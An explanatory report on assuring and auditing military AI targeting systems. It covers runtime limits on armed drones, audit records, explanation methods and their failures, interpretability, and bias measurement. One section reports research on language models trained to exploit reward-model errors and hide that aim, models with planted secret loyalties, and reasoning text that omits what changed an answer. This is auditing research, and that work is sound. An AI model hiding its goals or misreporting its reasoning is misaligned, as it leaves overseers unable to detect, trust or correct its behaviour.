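| Area | The predicted point of impact is inside the approved boundary | False GPS signals, wrong coordinates |
| Duration | The weapon will arrive before the approval expires | A clock error |
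| Altitude | The drone is between two stated heights | A faulty altimeter |
| Number of engagements | Releases so far are below the maximum | A restart that resets the count |

The code must still act early enough. If a bomb glides for 30 seconds and nobody can divert it, the code must block any release in the last 30 seconds before the approval expires.

Similar checks exist in civilian research. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most run-time assurance concerns the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions. It adds checks on whether a command would keep a car out of restricted areas and within its remaining budget.

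No comparable code can decide whether a target is lawful. Lawfulness can depend on whether a vehicle is military, whether the soldiers beside it are surrendering, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sensors do not measure any of these the way they measure altitude. A second neural network could estimate some of them, but the army would then have another unproved component to certify. Simple code can compare a target with a list of protected sites, but it would have protected the school in Minab only if the school had been on the list.

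The four limits reduce the harm a wrong label can cause. A drone that may attack only once, within a square kilometre that soldiers have just checked for civilians, is less dangerous than one that may search a whole province. But if a bus enters that square kilometre after the check, the drone can attack it without breaking any of the four limits.

The choice of fallback is also harder in war. Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*, describes an autonomous Royal Navy vessel that was crossing empty water at speed when it stopped abruptly. A helicopter then flew past its bow at 100 feet. The vessel had apparently interpreted the helicopter's tracking signal as a very fast boat. The stop did no harm on a clear day in British waters, but under fire it could have made the vessel an easy target.

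Holding fire can be just as dangerous, as it was when the Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to engage the Scud. If a drone flies home whenever its signal fades, an enemy can drive it away with a jammer. If it lands instead, the enemy can capture it. Simplex requires a fallback that brings the system to a state where it can safely remain, but in combat an opponent may be able to make every such state unsafe.

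## What audits of records, explanations and model internals establish

A run-time monitor can limit where an armed drone attacks, but it cannot show why the classifier labelled a bus as military. If someone orders a strike because of that label and the passengers die, investigators can examine the records that the army and the supplier kept. They can also run a program that produces an explanation of the label afterwards. If they have the weights, they can study the network's internal calculations.

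### What the records need to contain

An audit trail is the stored record from which investigators can reconstruct events. It has to begin long before the flight, with data provenance, the history of each training picture: where it came from, who labelled it and what instructions the labellers had. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard set of questions for summarising this history across a whole dataset, including why it was created, how it was collected and which uses would be unsuitable. A datasheet for the drone's training pictures could reveal a gap, such as a lack of civilian lorries in winter.

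The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) advises developers to start numbering versions of their code, models and datasets as early as possible. All three need version numbers because the same code produces a different network when it is trained on different pictures. The guide warns that gaps in this record can cause serious problems later. It also describes continuous deployment, in which software automatically puts each newly trained and validated model into service. A unit could then fly one version on Monday and another on Thursday, and a log entry that names only "the classifier" would not show which one was in use.

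A hash gives a more reliable identification than a version number. It is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single weight almost certainly changes it. Engineers can protect the log in a similar way by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

When each log entry's hash depends on the previous one, anyone who alters an entry must recalculate its hash and every later one. If the unit sends its latest hash to an outside office each evening, the office can detect the change, but it cannot tell from the hashes whether an entry was true when someone wrote it.

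After the strike on the bus, a good set of records would answer some questions and leave others open:

| Question | Record that answers it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which model produced the label? | Hash of the weights on the drone | Whether an older version would have been right, unless the army kept it |
| What did the model receive? | The picture as it entered the network, after cropping and compression | What the camera missed |
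| Who approved the label? | The analyst's name, the screen contents and the time of each action | Whether the analyst studied the picture or only read the label |
| Did the training pictures include such buses? | Datasheet and list of pictures | Whether those pictures affected this label |
| Why did the model choose "military"? | None | The reason |

Investigators can use the records to investigate the last question by experiment, but only if the picture was saved. They can run the same model on it again and reproduce the score of 0.91. They can then edit the picture so that the bus stands on tarmac instead of dirt, and run the model again. If the score falls to 0.2, the road surface mattered in this case.

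### Limits set by secrecy

Outside investigators may never see these records. Marijan notes that Israel has released little information about how the systems that suggest targets in Gaza work. She adds that commercial off-the-shelf technology makes it harder for commanders themselves to understand what they are using. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) had to rely on educated guesswork for the more secret types of military AI they surveyed in *Stop Saying "AI"*.

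Secrecy can also keep evidence from investigators within the same government. An accident investigator may have clearance for the analyst's log but not for the sensor that took the picture, while the supplier keeps the training data as a trade secret. A supplier can give an independent office a hash of an approved model, which the office can later use to verify whether the army flew that model. The hash doesn't reveal the model's weights. It also reveals nothing about the training pictures, so the army needs a contract that gives it access to them. Some laws also require record-keeping, but records create a military risk, because anyone who captures a drone that stores its pictures on board also gets the pictures.

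### How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work

For pictures, the usual post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, which colours the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. The simplest version uses the gradient. If S is the score for "military" and x the picture, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

A gradient saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Calculating it requires the model's weights. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two pictures.

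LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the model's outputs. It divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and records the score for each copy. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A large w₁ means that showing the first patch tended to raise the score.

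SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. Suppose the bus has luggage on its roof and stands on a dirt road. The classifier's score is 0.1 with both features hidden, 0.5 with only the luggage visible, 0.3 with only the road visible and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the luggage adds 0.4 if done first and 0.6 if done second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.5. Revealing the road adds 0.2 or 0.4, for an average of 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. With ten features there are 3,628,800 possible orders, so programs usually estimate the averages.

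An analyst who sees a roof highlighted on a saliency map still does not know whether the network mistook the luggage on it for a gun. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a picture of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so a map that highlights the dog does little to show that the network recognised a dog.

### Testing explanations on scrambled networks

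A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. That network could only guess the labels of new pictures, so a sound method should give it different maps from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

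When the team randomised the network's weights, maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps from two other popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Sign changes in its maps removed the correlation with the originals, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after the team had randomised many layers. An analyst who judged by eye could have accepted these maps as explanations of a network with randomised weights.

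*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises the test, reporting that its results depend on the pictures used. Guided BackProp passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. If the only object in a picture is a bird, even a random network's map may trace the bird, because there is little else to highlight.

The closest test to the drone's task used object detectors, which find objects in a picture as well as naming them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) combined three detectors with four explanation methods and scored how much randomising the detectors' weights changed the maps. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method, SSD scored 5 with every method, and Faster R-CNN scored 1 with two methods and 5 with the other two. The choice of detector mattered more than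 the choice of method. Small differences mean little, because the scores rest on the researchers' own inspection of 15 detections. Results also varied between types of object, so an army would have to repeat the check for buses, lorries and tanks, and again after a change of network.

Passing such a check is a minimum requirement. A map can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

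### When explanations disagree

People who use explanation methods often run several and get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

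Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in several ways. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists)/k.

If two explanation methods each list five features and three appear in both lists, their agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists. A study covering four datasets, six explanation methods and eight models found that the methods often disagreed. In the same study, 24 data scientists were shown pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

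If six methods explain the bus label and one highlights the vehicle instead of the road, a supplier can show the certifier only that one. The certifier can prevent this by naming the method before the supplier runs it, just as registering a test plan prevents a supplier from picking the best result.

### Proofs about what explanations cannot do

Better methods will not remove every disagreement, because mathematicians have proved that no method can have certain combinations of properties. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it gives the features sum to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline, as in the luggage example. It is linear if, when each feature contributes separately to the score, each feature's value depends only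 on that feature's contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Two hypothetical classifiers each give a bus a score for "military" that depends only on how much of it is covered in mud. The baseline is a clean bus, and the picture shows one half covered.

| Share covered in mud | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
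| 50% (the picture) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Because of completeness, any such method must give mud a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both models. But a little more mud would raise model A's score and lower model B's, so nobody can tell from the value 0.6 which model they have.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved this in general for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. Suppose a user wants to decide from the explanation whether a model has a certain behaviour near a given picture. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity the chance of reporting its absence when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Then

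sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives a sum of exactly 1. This is a worst-case result, so an explanation may still be informative about a particular model, but the user would need other evidence to know that. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets of tables and images.

They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. To test whether mud affects the network's scores, an investigator can add and remove mud in hundreds of pictures and record the results. The edited pictures must look realistic, or the experiment will measure how the network responds to bad editing.

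*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features usually appear together, no ranking of their importance to a model can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof takes four lines and has been verified with the proof checker Lean. Suppose dirt roads and track marks nearly always occur in the same pictures. One classifier may rely more on the road and a retrained version more on the marks, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking puts the road first for one and the marks first for the other, a stable ranking uses the same order for both, and a complete ranking allows no ties. If a supplier retrains a drone's network every week, the order of the listed reasons could therefore reverse without any change in accuracy. An honest report would treat the two features as tied.

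### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA tried to make explanations useful to soldiers. It planned its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 to help users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that the programme's user studies involved about 12,700 people, about 1,900 of them supervised by researchers.

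Turek, who worked on the programme at DARPA, reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. One of the programme's technical gains was a method that checked whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and raised its accuracy on similar types of aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent.

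An explanation tool can expose a fault by failing to produce sensible explanations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that was trained to play the video game Amidar and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. The researchers wanted their tool to produce statements such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy", which imply that the program would have acted differently without the enemy, but the tool could not produce sensible ones. After much debugging, they tried removing enemies, moving the player and marking parts of the board as already visited. The program's score collapsed each time. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general strategy for the tool to explain.

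In the team's main user study, people played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II and could hand one of two groups of soldiers to an AI. After seeing explanations, they had a better understanding of when the AI would do well, and they scored higher. They did not improve significantly from playing with the AI before they saw explanations. They studied the explanations in an after-action review because the AI was too complex to explain in real time. An earlier, more complex version of the game had failed because an hour of explanations could not cover everything the AI might do.

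### Do explanations improve operators' judgement?

Other experiments have given mixed results, and much depends on whether the explanation is accurate. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people answered questions about activities in videos with an AI's help. The AI's answers alone did not significantly improve their performance. Adding accurate explanations did, but people given inaccurate explanations did worse than those given no explanations. This is a serious problem for the drone, because nobody can directly check whether an explanation is accurate when the network's real reasons are unknown.

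Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebo explanations that gave no useful information. The useful ones significantly raised people's scores, but participants' ratings did not differ significantly between useful explanations, placebos and no explanation. An army that relied on a satisfaction survey of its analysts could therefore approve a worthless explanation tool.

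The effect of explanations also depends on the user's expertise. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites one in which explanations helped novices but hindered experts. The type of explanation may also matter, though studies conflict. In a study of 286 people, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found benefits from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the output, and shortcomings in confidence scores. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing confidence scores alone.

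Explanations can also make people trust wrong advice more, which Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel call the "white box paradox". Suppose analysts accept 60 per cent of the drone's wrong labels without a saliency map and 75 per cent with one. If they also accept more of the correct labels, they may report that the map made the system more useful. A trial must therefore include wrong labels and count how often analysts reject them. None of the studies above tested analysts deciding on strikes, so the army would have to run that trial itself.

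### Wood's argument about soldiers in action

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly serve the people who design and repair a system. When a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read its explanations during an attack. Its makers also cannot explain its decisions in advance, because they do not know exactly what it will encounter. Where a person can intervene, a short explanation may leave out the cause of a mistake, while a full one takes too long to read in combat.

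Wood thinks it is more important for soldiers to predict what a system will do than to understand how it works. He compares an opaque AI to a military dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but has trained with it long enough to know when it will misbehave. An animal psychologist who understands dogs better in general would predict this dog's behaviour less well. Wood therefore wants dedicated handlers who train with one system. He fears that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system.

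Wood's main historical example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 civilians. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines, and observes that the ship's Aegis combat system was explainable in principle.

The dog comparison has weaknesses. A dog keeps the same brain, but a supplier can replace a neural network overnight, and an operator's experience with the old version may not apply to the new one. A handler also sees what the dog does and learns from it, whereas a drone analyst may never find out whether a label was right. Predictions from experience are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where Turek reports that explanations helped most.

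An analyst who reviews a proposed target hours before a strike has time to read more than a sailor facing an approaching aircraft. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), published at the US military academy at West Point, calls for a higher priority for explainability in targeting. It cites Habsora, a system that Israeli officials credited with increasing the number of sites in Gaza that their forces could target. The institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* raises the question of whether a human decision is tainted if it relies on an output that nobody can explain.

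The StarCraft study supports both sides. Explanations helped users who were not AI developers, contrary to the strongest reading of Wood, but only in a review between games. This suggests using explanations to train the drone's analysts, with examples of wrong labels, instead of adding a saliency map to the screen during operations.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to find out what the numbers inside a network represent and how the network uses them. One simple tool is the probe. For each picture, an investigator records the values h in one layer of the drone's network and trains a small formula on them,

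p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability, to predict whether the bus stands on a dirt road. If the probe succeeds, the network has information about the road. It may not use that information, so the investigator next removes the part of h that the probe reads and checks whether the labels change. If buses on dirt roads stop receiving the label "military", the investigator has evidence of a shortcut that a saliency map could only hint at.

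A probe can find only what the investigator thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, a method that researchers have used widely on language models, produce a list of candidates instead. They rewrite each set of internal values as a sum of a few learned patterns d₁, d₂, …, by minimising

|h − Σaᵢdᵢ|² + λΣ|aᵢ|.

The first term penalises error, and the second pushes most of the amounts aᵢ to zero. Researchers look at the inputs that activate each pattern most strongly and give it a name, such as "flattery". The name is an interpretation, and the sum only approximates the original values. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did.

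Researchers can also trace how such patterns influence one another as a model produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated a pattern for Texas and then produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They found that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

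### Blind audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can test what auditors are able to discover by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who do not know about it to investigate. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to seek high scores from the programs that rate its answers during training, including by exploiting their errors. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong because it had learned that the programs gave such recipes higher scores. Four teams then had three days to investigate the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only send text and read the replies, did not.

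Four teams are too few to give a success rate. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the exercise does not show how much access to the weights helped on its own. It still supports giving certifiers more than black-box access. When Anthropic researchers later gave the same model to an AI agent, the agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42 per cent.

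*AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly did not reveal the behaviour. An AI investigator did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts and needed no access to its internals. Tools that examined the internals sometimes helped, but a tool that worked well alone did not always help the investigator. Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour, so a good result on one set of models may not carry over to a flaw introduced by an enemy or a careless supplier.

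DARPA's programme included work on poisoned image classifiers. These are models like the drone's that have been altered to give a wrong answer when a particular pattern appears in the picture. Turek reports that a person with an explanation tool detected poisoned models better than the automated systems of September 2020 did alone.

Some hidden behaviours may be impossible to detect efficiently, even for an auditor with full access. As with a falsification search, an audit that finds nothing is therefore stronger evidence if the same auditors have found most of the flaws planted in similar models.

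### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out what determined the answer. A staff officer who asks a model to compare two routes therefore can't assume that the text is a full record of how it reached its recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the method would work on newer ones.

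Explanations that a model gives afterwards can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that a model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. The evaluation group METR repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints too complicated for models to use without writing out the steps, and their written reasoning almost always revealed the hint. In the route comparison, the officer could trust a long fuel calculation more than a one-line reason for preferring the northern road. The officer could also change one fact, such as the state of a bridge, and see whether the recommendation changes.

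### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | Can prove | Can suggest | Can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, if complete and intact | Which model ran, on which picture, and whose account approved the label | That the analyst approved in haste, or that training pictures lacked such buses | That the army flew a version it had not approved |
| Post-hoc explanations | How the score responds to the changes that the method tried | Which feature to test next | No cause, unless further experiments support it |
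| Internals | That altering an internal signal changes the label on the pictures tested | That the network relies on a shortcut or has a hidden aim | That a suspected signal affects those pictures, but not every hidden flaw |
| Written reasoning | What text the model produced | What influenced the answer, especially if the task needed written steps | Very little, since the text can omit an influence |

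In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) see a role for explanations in certification but want developers to validate them first. After the strike on the bus, investigators could use a saliency map as a lead. If it highlights the dirt road, they can edit the road in several hundred stored pictures and measure how many labels change. If many do, they can use the version records to find other drones that carry the same network, and commanders can ground those drones while the supplier retrains it.

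## How bias is measured, and what the measures cannot settle

If the drone's classifier treats dirt roads as a sign of military vehicles, most of its mistakes will happen where few roads are paved. Bus passengers there will be in more danger than those in a city, even if the overall error rate is low and nobody intended the difference. A gap in error rates between groups, places or conditions is called differential performance. Testers can measure it, but someone still has to decide which gaps matter.

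### Four meanings of bias

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average. A program that always counts 10 per cent too many tanks is biased in this sense, even though its percentage error is the same in every region.

People also call a dataset biased when it does not represent the cases a system will meet. Counting the pictures in each group may not expose the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a collection with equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, in which the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger than the others.

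Labels can be biased too. If labellers mistook 100 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles in one region for military ones, and the network repeated their mistakes, a test against the same labels could show no false alarms when the true rate was 10 per cent.

Finally, a system can have unjust effects because of where people use it. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in shops in disproportionately non-white areas. Customers there would have faced most of the false accusations even if the program had been equally accurate for every face.

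Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that bias has meaning only relative to a chosen goal or reference. An army therefore needs to say which kind of bias it is looking for before it orders a test.

### Error rates by group

For a classifier, testers usually calculate four things separately for each group:

| Measure | Calculation within one group |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate (FPR) | Civilian vehicles labelled military, divided by all civilian vehicles |
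| Miss rate (FNR) | Military vehicles labelled civilian, divided by all military vehicles |
| Precision (PPV) | Military vehicles labelled military, divided by all vehicles labelled military |
| Calibration | Whether the scores match the facts, so that nine in ten vehicles scored 0.9 are military |

The false-alarm rate matters most to the passengers of a bus. An analyst who sees the label "military" on a screen needs to know the precision, which is the chance that the label is right.

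An overall figure can hide these differences or even reverse them. Suppose testers run the old version of the classifier on 900 civilian vehicles on paved roads and 100 on dirt roads. It raises false alarms for 2 per cent of the vehicles on paved roads and 20 per cent of those on dirt roads, or 38 in 1,000 overall. They then run the new version on 500 vehicles on each kind of road, and the rates are 1 per cent and 10 per cent, or 55 in 1,000 overall. The new version has halved the rate on both kinds of road, yet it looks worse overall because more of its test vehicles were on dirt roads. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

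### Why the measures conflict

It would seem fair to demand equal precision, equal miss rates and equal false-alarm rates everywhere. In general, no classifier can deliver all three. Consider two regions with 1,000 vehicles each, and a network with a precision of 80 per cent and a miss rate of 20 per cent in both:

| | Contested region | Quiet region |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 100 |
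| Military vehicles the network finds | 400 | 80 |
| All vehicles it labels military | 500 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles it labels military | 100 | 20 |
| All civilian vehicles | 500 | 900 |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 2.2% |

A civilian vehicle in the contested region is nine times as likely to receive the label "military", although the network meets the same standard of precision and the same miss rate in both places. The general formula comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If p is the share of vehicles that are military,

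FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If precision and miss rate are fixed, the false-alarm rate depends only on p. Better training cannot remove the conflict unless it makes the network practically perfect.

Chouldechova examined COMPAS, the secret model that US courts use to assess defendants. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The supplier replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were correct. In those data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision had to produce unequal rates of at least one kind of error.

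Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for true positives in both groups, and the same average score for true negatives. The two regions show why these conditions conflict. Let m be the average score of military vehicles and c the average score of civilian ones, the same in both places. In a calibrated system, the average score of all vehicles in a region equals the share that are military, so

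0.5m + 0.5c = 0.5 and 0.1m + 0.9c = 0.1.

The only solution is m = 1 and c = 0, so the network must be certain about every vehicle and always right. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the three conditions can hold together only with perfect prediction or with equal shares in both groups, and that approximate versions face the same limit. The result also applies to human judgement, so replacing the network with analysts would not avoid it.

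### The choice left to the authority

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Someone with authority over the drone has to choose which condition to give up, and every option has drawbacks.

Equal error rates would expose civilians in both regions to the same risk of a wrong label. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 20 per cent everywhere, precision would be 94 per cent in the contested region but only 64 per cent in the quiet one. Analysts would have to trust a "military" label less in the quiet region, where more than a third of those labels would be wrong. The army could instead fix precision at 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate at 2.2 per cent in both regions. Under the formula, the network would then have to miss 91 per cent of military vehicles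 in the contested region.

The right choice depends on how the label is used. Chouldechova analyses courts that punish high-risk defendants more severely, but notes that other authorities use such scores to decide who gets help. A false alarm that makes an analyst look again takes a little time, while one that leads to a strike can kill everyone on a bus. Where a strike could follow, a ceiling on the false-alarm rate in every region would protect civilians better than a demand for equal rates, because a supplier could equalise the rates by making the network worse in the region where it works well.

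An army could also require a higher score for "military" in one region than in another, because a drone can determine its location. Face recognition systems usually apply one threshold to everybody, because they cannot adjust it to the person in the picture. Raising a region's threshold would reduce false alarms in that region but increase misses, and commanders would have to accept the extra danger to their own soldiers.

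### How many cases a comparison needs

Before arguing about a gap, testers need enough data to know that it exists. To compare two groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of cases needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 means the test has at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap when none exists. The 0.84 gives it 80 per cent power, so it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For rates of 2 and 4 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058/0.0004, or about 1,140 cases per group.

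| True rates in the two groups | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2% and 20% | about 45 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% and 3% | about 3,820 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | about 11,700 |

Large gaps show up quickly. Small ones take far more data, and so does the same twofold gap in a more accurate system.

The army needs 1,140 different civilian vehicles from each region to compare false-alarm rates, and 1,140 military vehicles from each to compare miss rates of 2 and 4 per cent. In the quiet region, where one vehicle in ten is military, it would have to photograph about 11,400 vehicles to get enough military ones.

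### Small groups and chance findings

The worst errors may be confined to one combination of conditions, such as minibuses on dirt roads in one region. Five regions, four types of civilian vehicle and three road surfaces make 60 such groups. To have 1,140 vehicles in each group, the army would need 68,400. If it has 6,000, the average group contains 100, and some groups will contain almost none.

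If a group of 100 vehicles has a true false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, nearly one test in four will produce two or fewer false alarms. A tester could easily mistake the rate for 2 per cent. Ratios are even noisier, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, because both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain.

Testing many groups also produces gaps by chance. If the classifier treated all 60 groups identically, 60 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level would still flag about three. If the comparisons were independent, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one false finding. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. But this raises the number of cases needed to tell 2 from 4 per cent to about 2,540 per group, and without more data, real gaps are easier to miss.

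Testers usually do better to name a few important groups in advance and collect enough pictures of each. They can still search the remaining groups for large gaps, then check anything they find on new pictures. A supplier that reports "no significant difference" should also have to state how large a difference its test could have detected, because a test with 100 vehicles per group can miss large differences.

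### What face recognition shows

Among high-stakes uses of AI, face recognition has the best measurements of group differences. Much of the public attention to these differences began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). *Gender Shades* tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, which is a different task from recognising who the person is. Existing test collections contained few darker-skinned women (4.4 per cent of the people in one collection), so the researchers assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type.

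Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Those groups contained roughly 270 and 385 people, enough to detect a gap of that size. But only about eight of the darker-skinned women sat in European parliaments, so the comparison is partly between photographs from different countries. The programs tested are long out of date.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, has since tested hundreds of recognition programs. Each program compares two photographs and produces a similarity score. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above a set threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for one program at one threshold. The program falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35,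 and about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

Other programs show similar disparities. The Federation of American Scientists calculated from NIST's March 2025 data that, among the ten best performers, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Rates of missed matches differ much less between groups.

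The two errors also tend to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor photography can raise the miss rate for one group, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. False match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, so better cameras would do little about false matches. One possible reason for the difference is that the training data included too few people from a group.

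A false-match rate that is tiny for a single pair can produce frequent errors when a program searches a large database. NIST gives an invented example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men on file. The false-match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who is not on file returns somebody else about 18 per cent of the time, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18. A search for a man who is not on file does so about 0.8 per cent of the time, even though the database holds four times as many men as women.

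The problem persists in newer results. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST scientist, reports a test in which about one in 16 searches for East Asian women produced a false match. The size of each group in the database affects such figures, so they do not carry over directly to another database.

NIST also uses country of birth as an imperfect stand-in for ethnicity, and some apparent false matches may be two pictures of one person filed under different names. The chief scientist of one face-recognition company told the Federation that in practice his firm finds a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. But NIST's demographic tests use fairly good photographs, and there is some evidence that gaps widen as the task gets harder.

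Some developers have reduced the gaps in successive versions, while others have let them grow. NIST advises users to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives, which protects that group but causes more missed matches for everyone.

### Counterfactual tests

A comparison between groups cannot show what caused a gap. Buses in two regions, for example, may differ in age, colour and lettering, and may run on different road surfaces. A counterfactual test changes one attribute, holds the rest constant and runs the model again.

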